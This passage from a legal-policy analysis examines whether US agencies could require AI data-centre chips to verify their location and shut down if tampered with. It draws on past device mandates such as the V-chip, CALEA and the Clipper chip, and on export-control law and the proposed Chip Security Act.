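| Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), 1994 | Ability to carry out authorized wiretaps | Telephone companies' networks | FCC may set technical standards if the industry's are missing or deficient | "Information services" exempt |
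| V-chip provision, 1996 | Blocking of programmes by rating | Televisions with screens of 13 inches or more | FCC writes the rules and oversees industry standards | Only those sold with a television tuner and a large enough screen |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), section 1201(k), 1998 | Obedience to a copy-control signal | Analogue video cassette recorders | None | Excluded |

None of these laws covers an AI chip in a data centre, but they still affect the sample rule because judges compare them with the general language an agency relies on. Judge Edwards did this in the broadcast flag case, when he compared the tuner law with the FCC's claim of authority.

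### Televisions inside computers

The caption law, *Public Law 101-431* (1990), directs the FCC to require caption decoders in "apparatus designed to receive television pictures" if the screen measures at least 13 inches. The V-chip law has similar wording. By the late 1990s some personal computers contained television tuners, and the FCC's *Technical Requirements to Enable Blocking of Video Programming based on Program Ratings* (1998) applied the V-chip rule to a computer only if the customer bought it together with a tuner and a large enough screen. A computer that only played video from the internet did not need a V-chip.

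The FCC had also proposed to cover plug-in tuner boards for digital television, but it conceded after BSA, a software trade group, objected that a circuit board has no screen. The FCC read the statute just as literally when Philips asked it to exempt sets in hotels and hospitals. It refused because Congress had made an exception only for small screens.

A limit in inches is easy for manufacturers to follow, but customers could avoid it by buying the board and the monitor separately, which gave them a television without a V-chip. The FCC said it would reconsider if this became a problem. Two years later, it was stricter about captions. The FCC's *Closed Captioning Requirements for Digital Television Receivers* (2000) covered every digital tuner, with or without a screen. The two positions are hard to reconcile, since both laws have the 13-inch limit and both tell the FCC to keep the feature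 available as technology changes.

Manufacturers also argued in 2000 that the FCC could require only the minimum functions in the industry's own caption standard. The agency required more, including a choice of eight fonts, three sizes and several colours. It pointed out that Congress had told it to set "performance and display standards" and had wanted deaf viewers to have access "to the fullest extent made possible by technology". Those words gave the FCC much more discretion than "adequately" had in the 1980 tuner case. Toshiba expected the decoder to cost less than a couple of dollars per television once mass production began.

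Congress extended the caption duty to computers in 2010. *FCC Releases IP Video Closed Captioning Rules*, a 2012 notice from the law firm Wiley, lists smartphones, tablets and PCs among the affected devices. The current rule, in the eCFR's *Closed caption decoder and display requirements for apparatus*, covers the device and any video player that the manufacturer installs on it or tells customers to install. A manufacturer can ask for a waiver if the device is mainly for something other than video, or if it has several purposes and its "essential utility" lies outside video.

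Congress can order a feature in a general-purpose computer, and has done so. But the caption rule applies only to computers with a video player, while the sample rule would apply to a chip whatever program it was running. The caption rule also exempts professional equipment that the public does not normally use, which would include nearly every machine in a data centre.

### The Rio and the hard drive

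The Audio Home Recording Act is a bargain between recorder makers and record companies, which feared digital copying for the same reason as the television studios. The Act, printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media*, bans making, importing or distributing a consumer digital audio recorder without the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. This system lets people make unlimited copies of an original but stops them copying those copies. Manufacturers also pay a royalty of 2 per cent of the price, at first capped at $8 for most devices. In exchange, Congress barred copyright suits over the sale of recorders and over home taping for private use.

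The Act itself bans products and services whose primary purpose or effect is to bypass the copying controls. Copyright owners enforce the Act by suing, and a court may award them up to $2,500 per device. The Secretary of Commerce can certify other systems that prevent unauthorized serial copying and check whether a rival system is equivalent, but can't extend the Act to a new kind of machine.

The limits of the Act became clear when Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a portable MP3 player that could be loaded only from a personal computer. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) asked a court to stop sales because the Rio lacked the copying controls and Diamond had paid no royalties.

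The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against RIAA in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999). The Act applies to a machine that can copy a "digital musical recording", which Congress defined as an object containing only sounds and material incidental to them. A compact disc fits this definition, but a hard drive does not because it also holds word processors, databases and other programs. The Rio copied only from hard drives and could not record a broadcast, so it was not a digital audio recording device.

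The court added that computers are not recording devices under the Act either. The test is the primary purpose of a machine's recording function, and a computer mainly records data and programs. A Senate report had said that the typical personal computer would fall outside the definition, even though it could copy music.

The trial judge had worried that this reading would "effectively eviscerate" the Act, since anyone could avoid the controls by passing music through a computer. The Ninth Circuit conceded that this might be true, but thought the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". Diamond, relying on an affidavit from someone who had taken part in the negotiations, said the computer industry would have vigorously opposed the bill if the drafters had not left computers out. That is one party's account, though it fits the text and the Senate report.

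The exclusion hurt the record companies badly. By 1999, according to the court, people were by most accounts using MP3 mainly to trade illicit recordings, and they did so on computers. Congress had required the controls in specialised machines just before copying moved to general-purpose computers.

A law on AI chips would face a similar difficulty, because data-centre processors also run weather models and other scientific simulations. If Congress covered only chips "designed or marketed" primarily for AI, a maker could sell nearly the same chip as a scientific processor, and the Rio case suggests that judges would apply the definition even if it defeated the purpose of the law. A definition based on measured performance would be harder to escape, but it would also cover chips that never run an AI model.

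### Wiretaps without a prescribed design

Police once tapped a telephone by connecting to the copper wire that ran to the caller's house. Digital networks made that much harder, and Congress responded with the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), or CALEA. The act requires telephone companies to ensure that their networks can isolate a customer's communications and deliver them to investigators who have a court order or other lawful authority.

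In CALEA, Congress required a result and left the engineering to industry. The Act does not authorize any law enforcement agency to require "any specific design of equipment", or to prohibit a company from adopting any feature. Carriers comply if they follow a published industry standard. If no standard exists, or if a government agency or anyone else believes the standard is deficient, that agency or person can petition the FCC to write one. The FCC's standard must use cost-effective methods, protect the privacy of communications the government is not authorized to intercept, keep down the cost to residential customers, encourage new technology and allow a reasonable time for the transition.

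The bar on dictating designs therefore applies to the police and the FBI. It does not mention the FCC, whose technical standards may affect design considerably. Manufacturers must still supply carriers with the features needed for compliance, in reasonable time and at a reasonable charge. A law on AI chips could likewise require cloud companies to know where their processors are, and require chip makers to sell them the means to check. That would be weaker than the sample rule, since a buyer outside the regulated group could still get a chip without the feature.

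CALEA also restricts location data separately, even though Congress wrote the statute to help the police. Some surveillance orders let investigators collect only the numbers that a person dials, without hearing the calls. When investigators have only such an order, the data that carriers must make available may not reveal the subscriber's location, except to the extent that the telephone number shows it.

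AI data centres would mostly fall under CALEA's exemption for information services. Congress defined these services as offering a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" or otherwise handling information "via telecommunications", which fairly describes a company that runs AI models for customers over the internet. CALEA also exempts private networks, and that exemption would cover much of the traffic between a data centre's own machines.

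### Broadband and the information-services exemption

As people moved from telephones to the internet, law enforcement agencies challenged the exemption. In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply CALEA to broadband providers and to companies that carry telephone calls over the internet. The FCC agreed in 2005. It relied on a clause that lets it treat a company as a telecommunications carrier if the company's service replaces "a substantial portion" of local telephone service and the public interest favours doing so.

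But the FCC had already classified broadband as an information service under another statute with an almost identical definition, and the Supreme Court had upheld that decision. The agency answered that under CALEA it could split a single service in two. The wiretap duty applied to carrying the customer's data, which was telecommunications, while storing e-mail and hosting websites remained exempt.

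In *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's order by two votes to one. Judge Sentelle noted that CALEA exempts companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, which suggests that Congress expected some companies to provide telecommunications as well. He found the FCC's reading reasonable, and under *Chevron* the court could not replace a reasonable reading with "an even better" one.

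Judge Edwards, who had written the broadcast flag opinion a year earlier, dissented. An information service is by definition something a company offers via telecommunications, so if the FCC could always strip out the telecommunications part, the exemption would protect nothing. He called the agency's reasoning "utter gobbledygook". By the same logic, he wrote, the FCC could declare cinemas to be radio broadcasters whenever that would help it control indecency. Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, also thought the decision went against what Congress intended. He said it stretched a law for "the telephone system of 1994 to cover the Internet of 2006", according to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*.

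The result probably still stands even though the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, because the Court said that earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions remain precedents. The clause on replacing telephone service also expressly leaves the finding to the FCC, and judges still respect that kind of delegation. Sentelle's treatment of the exemption is weaker support for any new claim, because he did not hold that splitting a service was the best reading of CALEA. A judge who had to find the best reading today might well side with Edwards.

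An agency would have to go much further than the FCC did to apply CALEA to data centres, because it would need to show that renting out processors replaces local telephone service, which is implausible. Even then, the statute would give it power over interception, which has no obvious connection to shutting down a chip that someone has opened.

### The "no mandate" clause

The DMCA protects the digital locks that copyright owners put on their works. It forbids breaking locks that control access, and selling products designed mainly for breaking locks. This put makers of ordinary devices at legal risk, because a lock often works only if the playing device recognises it, and a court might have treated a computer that ignored a lock as a tool for breaking it.

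Congress dealt with the risk in section 1201(c)(3) of Title 17 (Copyrights) of the U.S. Code. Under this clause, nothing in section 1201 requires a "consumer electronics, telecommunications, or computing product" to respond to any particular protection measure, as long as the product does not otherwise break the ban on circumvention tools. A computer maker may therefore ignore a studio's new copy-control code, but may not sell a machine built mainly to crack it.

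The same section contains one exception, for analogue video cassette recorders, which had to obey a copy-control signal that degrades or prevents a recording. Lawyers often call the signal Macrovision, after the company behind it. Seltzer (2006), in *Internet Law 2006*, a set of course materials, summarises the DMCA as mandating no particular technological design apart from Macrovision compliance in analogue recorders.

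The exception required VHS recorders to comply within 18 months, but applied to recorders in the fading Beta format only once makers sold 1,000 in the United States in a calendar year. It exempted professional recorders and second-hand machines. No agency had power to update the list, and copyright owners could sue over violations. Congress also barred studios from using the signal to stop people recording free broadcast television, though they could use it on rented tapes, pay-per-view events and subscription channels. Five years later, the FCC's flag order dealt with free broadcast television without any such instruction from Congress.

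The challengers in the flag case used this history to argue that the FCC could not impose a mandate because Congress had, in EFF's summary, "expressly declined to adopt such a mandate in the DMCA". The court did not need this argument to decide the case, and the argument is too broad. The phrase "Nothing in this section" limits only section 1201. The clause also concerns how a device responds to locks on copyrighted works, which has little to do with where a processor is located. It would not prevent an agency with a separate power from issuing the sample rule.

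### The Clipper chip

The executive branch has also tried to spread a hardware feature without legally requiring it. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the National Security Agency had designed. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government bodies each held half of it. During an encrypted call, the chip sent an extra block of data. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves of the key, unlock the block and listen to the call.

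No statute required anyone to use the chip, and the 1994 government standard describing it was voluntary. The administration relied instead on government purchasing and export controls. It bought thousands of telephone devices containing the chip from AT&T, hoping that large orders would lower the price and set a standard. It also offered easier export approval for products with the chip, when strong encryption was subject to the same controls as weapons. In the terms used for the sample rule, the first was a condition of government purchase and the second was a licence condition.

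Few private customers wanted a telephone whose keys the government held, and foreign buyers had even less reason to want one. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also found a way around the mechanism. The receiving chip checked the extra block with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. A computer could try random blocks until one passed. The call would then go through encrypted, but the block would contain nothing investigators could use. By 1996 the administration had abandoned the chip.

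Blaze did not have to open the chip to attack it, and the secrecy of its design did not stop him. Even if a rule required the chip to stop working when someone tampered with it, the chip would not detect this kind of attack.

Congress passed CALEA during the Clipper dispute and declined to require anything similar to Clipper. Under CALEA, a carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's communications unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Clipper's failure shows how little the government's purchasing power achieves when customers dislike a feature and have alternatives. The government is in a stronger position with today's AI chips, because buyers have few other suppliers and want the chips badly enough to accept terms they dislike.

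### The Hollings bill

In March 2002 Senator Ernest Hollings, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act. It would have applied to any "digital media device", which the bill defined to include hardware or software that reproduces, displays, or retrieves and transfers copyrighted works in digital form. That definition would have covered every personal computer and much of the software that runs on one.

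The bill gave copyright owners, device makers and consumer groups a year to agree on a standard for copy protection. The FCC would then have made the standard compulsory, or written its own if they failed to agree. The bill would have made it illegal to sell a digital media device without the protection or to remove that protection. It came closer than any other proposal of the period to the domestic version of the sample rule, because it required a function in general-purpose machines, banned tampering and put an agency in charge of the details.

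Disney and other studios supported the idea. Intel and other technology companies opposed it, arguing that government standards would slow innovation and damage useful products. Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, also opposed it. The bill never reached a vote.

Because Hollings's bill failed, the FCC had no express authority over copy protection in hardware when it adopted the much narrower broadcast flag, twenty months after he introduced the bill. Ted Stevens, who cosponsored the bill, later sponsored the attempt to revive the flag.

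### Whether Congress has reserved the choice

On one reading of this history, Congress reserves decisions about machine design for itself. It named each feature, usually named the devices, and often left the agency only the technical details. In the 1990s it repeatedly exempted computers. When Hollings proposed giving the FCC general power over copy protection, Congress did not act. On this reading, an agency that claims a similar power under old, general statutory language is making a decision that Congress has always made.

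A competing reading is that Congress acted piecemeal, responding to problems as industries and public groups raised them. Deaf viewers needed captions, and the FBI needed wiretaps. If Diamond's witness was right, the 1992 recording law left out computers because their makers negotiated that exclusion. That deal does not imply any view about national security or AI. The limiting clauses in CALEA and the DMCA also apply only to the law or section in which they appear, which is how Congress writes when it wants to leave other powers unchanged.

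The piecemeal reading fits the history better. The 2010 caption law would be hard to explain if Congress had a settled policy of sparing computers. Congress also gave the FCC broad discretion over caption displays, which shows that it will sometimes delegate design choices. It has given other agencies wide powers to set safety standards for whole classes of product, such as cars.

This helps an agency less than it may seem, because an agency needs a statute in any case and a challenger does not have to prove that Congress reserved anything. The challenger can use the feature laws as evidence of what general words mean. As with the flag, the FCC's broad reading of section 302a would have made the caption and V-chip laws unnecessary. The FCC could reply that Congress passed those laws to compel it to act. That reply works for captions and the V-chip, where Congress gave the FCC direct instructions,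 but less well for the recording law and the DMCA, in which Congress ordered features in electronic devices and gave the FCC no role.

The evidence is much weaker against an agency that has express power over the product or transaction in question. For example, a judge interpreting a statute on export licences would learn little from how Congress treated hard drives in 1992. The Clinton administration used export approvals to promote Clipper without asking Congress for a new law, and the Chip Security Act would add location checks to the export system instead of giving the FCC general power over computers.

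## Export licences, supply-chain rules and emergency powers

BIS has a firmer legal basis for the sample rule than the FCC, at least for exported chips. It already decides which AI chips companies may sell to foreign customers, and Congress has let it attach conditions to its licences. For sales between Americans, the government would have to use supply-chain rules and emergency powers that Congress wrote for other problems.

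### What the Export Control Reform Act covers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the President power to control trade in "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military or similar uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this power through detailed regulations. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), summarises them. The regulations list the controlled items, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends mainly on why the item is listed and where it is going.

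ECRA covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers. It defines an in-country transfer as a change in the user or use of an item within a single foreign country, so a sale from California to Texas does not count as one.

BIS's regulations cover some foreign-made products as well as goods exported from the United States. Otherwise they would miss most AI chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. The regulations apply to a foreign-made product if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also apply to certain products that a foreign factory makes with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every factory that makes advanced chips depends on American tools, so BIS can require a licence for a chip sent directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, a shipment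 the FCC has no power to stop.

BIS may refuse a licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions, and ECRA allows conditions on foreign buyers as well as American sellers. Typical conditions forbid resale, restrict who may use the item, or require the buyer to admit inspectors. BIS also issues licence exceptions, which are standing permissions for anyone who meets published terms. Anyone who wilfully breaks these rules faces up to 20 years in prison.

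A company will find it hard to challenge a condition in court. ECRA exempts most of BIS's work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on which the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright*. A challenger has to show that BIS clearly went beyond its powers, not just that another reading of ECRA is better. After BIS restricted exports to Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, the company argued that ECRA didn't allow restrictions on human rights grounds. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit found that the company was unlikely to win because it could not show a clear violation.

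### The H200 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, to China if the US government received 25 per cent, but he did not specify of what sum. Until then BIS had reviewed such sales with a presumption of denial, which some lawyers described as an effective ban. On 15 January 2026 BIS switched to case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips going to China and Macau. It also required a qualified independent US laboratory to test the chips first and confirm that they did not exceed the permitted performance.

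A chip from Taiwan has to enter the United States before it can go to China, and the US government collects a 25 per cent import tariff when it arrives. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) cites media reports that collecting this tariff is widely accepted as the real purpose of the American review.

The testing requirement applies to the physical chip as well as the buyer, so an exporter can't meet it with a promise alone. But the laboratory only measures what the chip already does, so makers don't have to add any functions. The performance limits have had more effect on design. Nvidia created the A800, and later the H20, to fall within the limits then in force so that it could sell them in China. The limits come close to a design mandate, but only for makers that want to sell in China.

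Congress limited what BIS can ask for by providing in ECRA that "no fee may be charged in connection with" a licence application. The administration imposed the 25 per cent charge under a different statute, section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President "adjust" imports that threaten national security. CRS considers it debatable whether this avoids the ban on fees, since "in connection with" may cover a charge under any statute. No court seems to have interpreted the clause. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, and the Supreme Court has applied that ban to taxes on services closely tied to exporting, such as insurance on a shipment.

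If BIS required location verification, an exporter's engineering costs would not trigger either limit, because the exporter would be paying its own staff rather than the government. The limits could matter if BIS ran the servers that check the chips and charged exporters for each chip.

### Whether BIS could already require location checks

In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that BIS can already tie export permission to a chip's security features, and points out that it did so in January 2025. BIS offered bulk permission to approved operators of foreign data centres if they could verify that their chips had stayed in the right country, and it named timed location checks as one method. The offer was part of a much larger rule that restricted AI chip exports to all but 18 countries. BIS announced in May 2025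 that it would not enforce the larger rule. It objected to the rule on policy grounds and did not disclaim its legal authority.

Burga's other precedent is a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from the usual export restrictions if the owner encrypted it to a set standard. Large cloud companies now advertise that they meet this standard. The rule is a looser comparison because it concerned how people handle data, not what a manufacturer builds.

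Burga also drafted a rule to change the January 2025 regulations, which let a company in a partly restricted country receive up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. No cap applied to the country as a whole, and a smuggler could set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars. The draft would cut the allowance to 200 for the less trusted destinations and restore the full 1,700 for chips that BIS had certified as secure. To qualify, a chip would have to support regular location checks, become much less useful for prohibited work, or both. It would also have to resist tampering or show signs of it. These terms resemble the export version of the sample rule, except that a maker could ignore them and accept the smaller allowance.

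ECRA does not distinguish between licence conditions on the sale of a product and conditions on its design, and BIS has long sorted chips by their technical features. An opponent could still argue that a condition should concern only the sale, because the exporter may be a server company that has no control over what Nvidia puts in its chips. But an exporter that can't obtain a compliant chip is in the same position as one whose chip is too powerful.

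A better objection is that a condition must serve the purposes of the Act, because otherwise BIS could demand anything in return for a licence. Location verification easily meets this test, since it shows whether a chip has gone somewhere BIS did not allow. The shutdown duty is less directly related to those purposes, but BIS could defend it as protecting the key on which the location check depends. No maker can yet supply such a chip. Because BIS may refuse licences outright, a condition that nobody can meet might still be lawful, but it would have the same effect as a refusal.

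A licence condition also has no effect on exports to countries where no licence is needed, and smugglers look for such countries. BIS can extend the licence requirement to more countries, as it did in January 2025, but this does some harm to relations with allies and to American sales. Burga opposes requiring features that still need years of research, but thinks it would be reasonable to have a general requirement for timed location checks, which use functions the chips already have. BIS could very likely impose that requirement under ECRA today.

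### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make that option mandatory. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, presented the bill as a way to keep exported chips from the Chinese military.

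Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products that go to a foreign country or change hands inside one. The Secretary would first consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has diverted the product to a "destination of concern", which includes every country under a US arms embargo.

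The word "mechanism" suggests a part of the chip, but the bill defines it to include physical security measures such as on-site audits. The bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a revised version for the annual defence bill in June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It lists these options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the approved user keeps the chips;
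- periodic attestations from an American company, its subsidiary or another trusted body that it can account for every chip and has kept secure control of them;
- timed location checks against a trusted server, using software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips.

A company could carry out the audits and attestations without changing the chip. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), a campaign group's appeal to members of the committee, nevertheless described the bill as requiring manufacturers "to implement technical security measures". Commerce could require such measures, but it could also accept an inspector's check of chips against a list of serial numbers.

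Lawmakers have weakened the Chip Security Act since its introduction in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the committee's text with the original. Huizenga's June version loosens some terms further.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026, committee | June 2026, Huizenga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring a mechanism | 180 days | One year | One year |
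| Strength of that duty | – | "To the maximum extent practicable" | As far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Reports to BIS of failed checks and tampering | Compulsory, within 180 days | Compulsory, in a rule due within one year | Optional for Commerce |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due in one year | Due in two years | Due in two years, then annually for three |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

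The June version covers high-performance chips, and computers containing them, that BIS already controls under particular classification numbers, as well as products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". It excludes ordinary central processors, network switch chips and anything that its maker did not design or market for data centres. The marketing test allows the kind of avoidance that the Rio music player made possible, because a smuggler can fill a data centre with powerful graphics cards that their maker sold for gaming. The duties would apply to companies that design chips, such as Nvidia, but not to those that only fabricate them, such as TSMC.

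Even if Congress enacted the bill, it would fall short of the sample rule. Evidence of tampering might lead to a report to BIS, but the bill would not require the chip to shut down. Under the June version, Commerce would study ways to prevent tampering, including what it would cost an attacker to defeat them at scale, and could later require exported chips to include the better ones. Only this part of the bill comes close to a design mandate, and Commerce might not act on it until about four years after enactment.

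### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint that tracking might be infeasible is much weaker now that Nvidia has released its own tracking tool. The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that makers would sell the same chips in the United States, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where sensitive government and military chips are, or even disable them. It also objects that the Senate bill would have officials study ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips work, which it regards as a step towards a kill switch.

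The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, backdoors and spyware. The group relies on a clause stating that nothing in the bill may be construed as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

The clause in Huizenga's June version does not prohibit kill switches. It states only that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require one. A later Secretary who wanted a shutdown function could look to ECRA's general power over licences, and the same list of clauses preserves Commerce's other enforcement authority under that Act. Congress would have to prohibit kill switches expressly to rule this out.

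The security objection is still weaker against location checks than against a shutdown function. A signed reply to a timed message shows roughly where the chip is, to within tens to hundreds of miles by Burga's estimate, and contains no command that could stop it. Audits add nothing to the chip that an attacker could exploit. The objection applies fully to the second half of the sample rule, because a circuit that can disable a chip is dangerous in every country where the maker sells it.

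Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, criticises the bill from the opposite side. The bill requires only "periodic" inspections, and Rehman argues that they should be random because an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long and assumes that industry lobbying extended them. The point about inspections is sound, but Commerce could fix the problem by rule, because periodic inspections can still be unannounced.

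### The annual defence bill

Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so sponsors of smaller bills try to attach them to it. Newsroom America reported that by November 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills competing for inclusion in that year's bill. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

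The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) came out on 8 December and runs to more than 4,000 pages. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week.

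The bill would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Remote access has been a weak point in export control because a customer abroad can rent a chip over the internet without the chip moving.

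### Whether the bill shows that BIS lacks the power

An opponent might argue that Congress would not need a bill on location checks if BIS could already require them. Judges sometimes accept this argument. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco products as they were then sold, partly because Congress had passed six statutes on tobacco since 1965 while the agency denied having that power. BIS has instead acted as if it had the power, offering permission on the basis of location checks months before anyone introduced the Chip Security Act.

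The bill's wording also weakens the argument. Its main provision says that the Secretary "shall require" a mechanism, which is how Congress orders an agency to act, whether or not the agency already has the power. A violation of the new section would count as a violation of ECRA, so the drafters seem to have seen it as an addition to the existing system. Some other provisions look like new grants of power. One would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, "in addition to" its present authority. The drafters may have doubted whether BIS could already keep such a record, but since Commerce can already demand information from exporters, they may only have wanted to remove any doubt.

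The defence bill's proposed statutory ban on Chinese vehicles is a counterexample. It would last until at least 2042, although a Commerce regulation of early 2025 already keeps most Chinese carmakers out of the American market. The bill does not imply that Commerce lacked the power to issue that regulation. Congress may want a rule that a later administration cannot withdraw. General Motors and Toyota lobbied for the ban, and companies planning factories have obvious reasons to prefer a statute.

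The argument is stronger against a domestic mandate. Under another clause in Huizenga's June version, nothing directs the Secretary to apply the requirements to chips in the United States. If Congress enacted that clause, BIS could hardly claim that lawmakers expected it to regulate domestic sales.

### A chip made in Arizona and sold in Texas

Suppose a Californian company designs an AI chip, TSMC makes it in Arizona, and a company in Texas buys it for its own data centre. ECRA gives BIS very little power over that sale because it involves no export, though BIS could act against a seller who knew that the buyer planned to smuggle the chip abroad.

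A court would probably find that BIS exceeded ECRA if it required the feature in every chip sold domestically, even under the lenient standard applied to Changji Esquel. BIS could cite a general clause that lets it take other actions necessary to carry out the Act, and argue that export controls will have gaps until every chip has the feature, because any domestic buyer might resell to a smuggler. Congress could act on that reasoning, as the Supreme Court's decision on home-grown marijuana shows. But almost any valuable product can be smuggled, so the same reasoning would give BIS power over the domestic sale of everything on its control list, including machine tools and many ordinary electronic parts.

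The Texan company might still receive a chip with location verification if the designer built the feature into every chip rather than only exported ones, but the company would have no duty to leave it switched on.

### The programme on foreign-adversary technology

The Commerce Department has a separate programme for technology that is already on the American market. A 2019 order by President Trump lets the Secretary of Commerce block transactions in information and communications technology if a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia, could use them to harm national security. The technology must come from a company that the adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The FCC bans similar equipment through its Covered List, but Commerce can also act against software and products that need no FCC approval. In 2024 Commerce used the programme to ban sales of antivirus software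 from the Russian company Kaspersky.

The connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 is the most ambitious use of the programme. Commerce feared that China or Russia could use cars' cellular, satellite and Wi-Fi links to collect data or take control of the cars remotely. The rule bars cars whose connection or automated driving software comes from companies with ties to either country, starting with the 2027 model year. A similar ban on connection hardware starts with the 2030 model year. Carmakers have to certify that they have checked their suppliers.

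A carmaker can replace a banned part and keep selling, so the rule works as a design mandate that excludes certain parts. It applies to the whole industry, covering cars built in Michigan as well as imports. Commerce can also allow a risky transaction subject to measures that reduce the risk. If a Chinese company wanted to sell AI servers in the United States, Commerce could in theory require tamper-evident hardware as a condition of approval.

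The programme would not cover the chip from Arizona, because no Chinese or Russian company designed, made or supplied it. TSMC's part in making the chip doesn't change this, because Taiwan is not on the list of foreign adversaries. The order applies to technology based on where it comes from, so smugglers' interest in sending the chip to China would not bring it under the programme. To require location verification in American chips, the President would have to rewrite the order within the limits of the emergency statute that supports it.

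### The emergency statute after *Learning Resources*

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) applies once the President declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The government may then investigate, regulate, compel or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". Presidents have mostly used IEEPA for sanctions. They also used it to keep export controls running from 2001 until the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) replaced the expired export statute in 2018, so it could probably support the export version of the sample rule.

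In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court refused to read the word "regulate" in IEEPA as including a power to impose tariffs. CRS notes that the Court contrasted IEEPA with section 232, which does authorize duties. The decision makes broad readings of IEEPA riskier, including any argument that "regulate" covers chip design. The connected-vehicle rule does not seem to be in danger, because it prohibits transactions and IEEPA lists "prohibit" among the President's powers.

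The foreign-interest requirement is an even greater obstacle. When a Californian company owns a chip outright and sells it to a Texan one, no foreigner has an obvious interest in it. Courts have read "any interest" broadly in sanctions cases, and the government could argue that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has an interest in the chip until it leaves the Arizona factory. That argument would fail for a chip made in an American-owned factory, so the duty would depend on who owned the factory.

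The government would have a better case at the border. The President could declare an emergency over chip smuggling and prohibit imports of AI chips that can't verify their location. Because most advanced chips come from Taiwan, such an order would cover much of the domestic market. A challenger would argue that emergency measures must deal with the declared threat, and that a rule on chips entering the country does little about chips leaving it. The US Court of International Trade accepted a similar argument in 2025 when it struck down tariffs that the President had justified by drug trafficking. The Supreme Court decided the tariff dispute on a different ground in *Learning Resources*, so the question remains open.

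The President could also use tariffs to encourage safety features. The section 232 proclamation of January 2026 already exempts chips for American data centres from the 25 per cent tariff, and Commerce may add exemptions for other uses. A revised proclamation could limit the data-centre exemption to chips that verify their location. There is precedent for import charges under section 232, since the Supreme Court allowed the President to impose licence fees under it in 1976. The location condition would be harder to justify, because the investigation behind the tariff found that the United States depended too heavily on foreign chips, not that its chips lacked safety features. Buyers could also pay the tariff on chips without the feature, and the tariff would not apply to chips made in Arizona.

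Section 606(c) of the Communications Act, another emergency power, does not require a foreign interest. During a war or national emergency, it lets the President suspend or amend the FCC's rules for devices that emit radio energy, which include AI chips. Those rules deal mainly with radio interference, so the power to amend them is a weak basis for mandating unrelated safety features. The President may also close down devices, but only those that could serve as navigational aids more than five miles away.

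### The Defense Production Act

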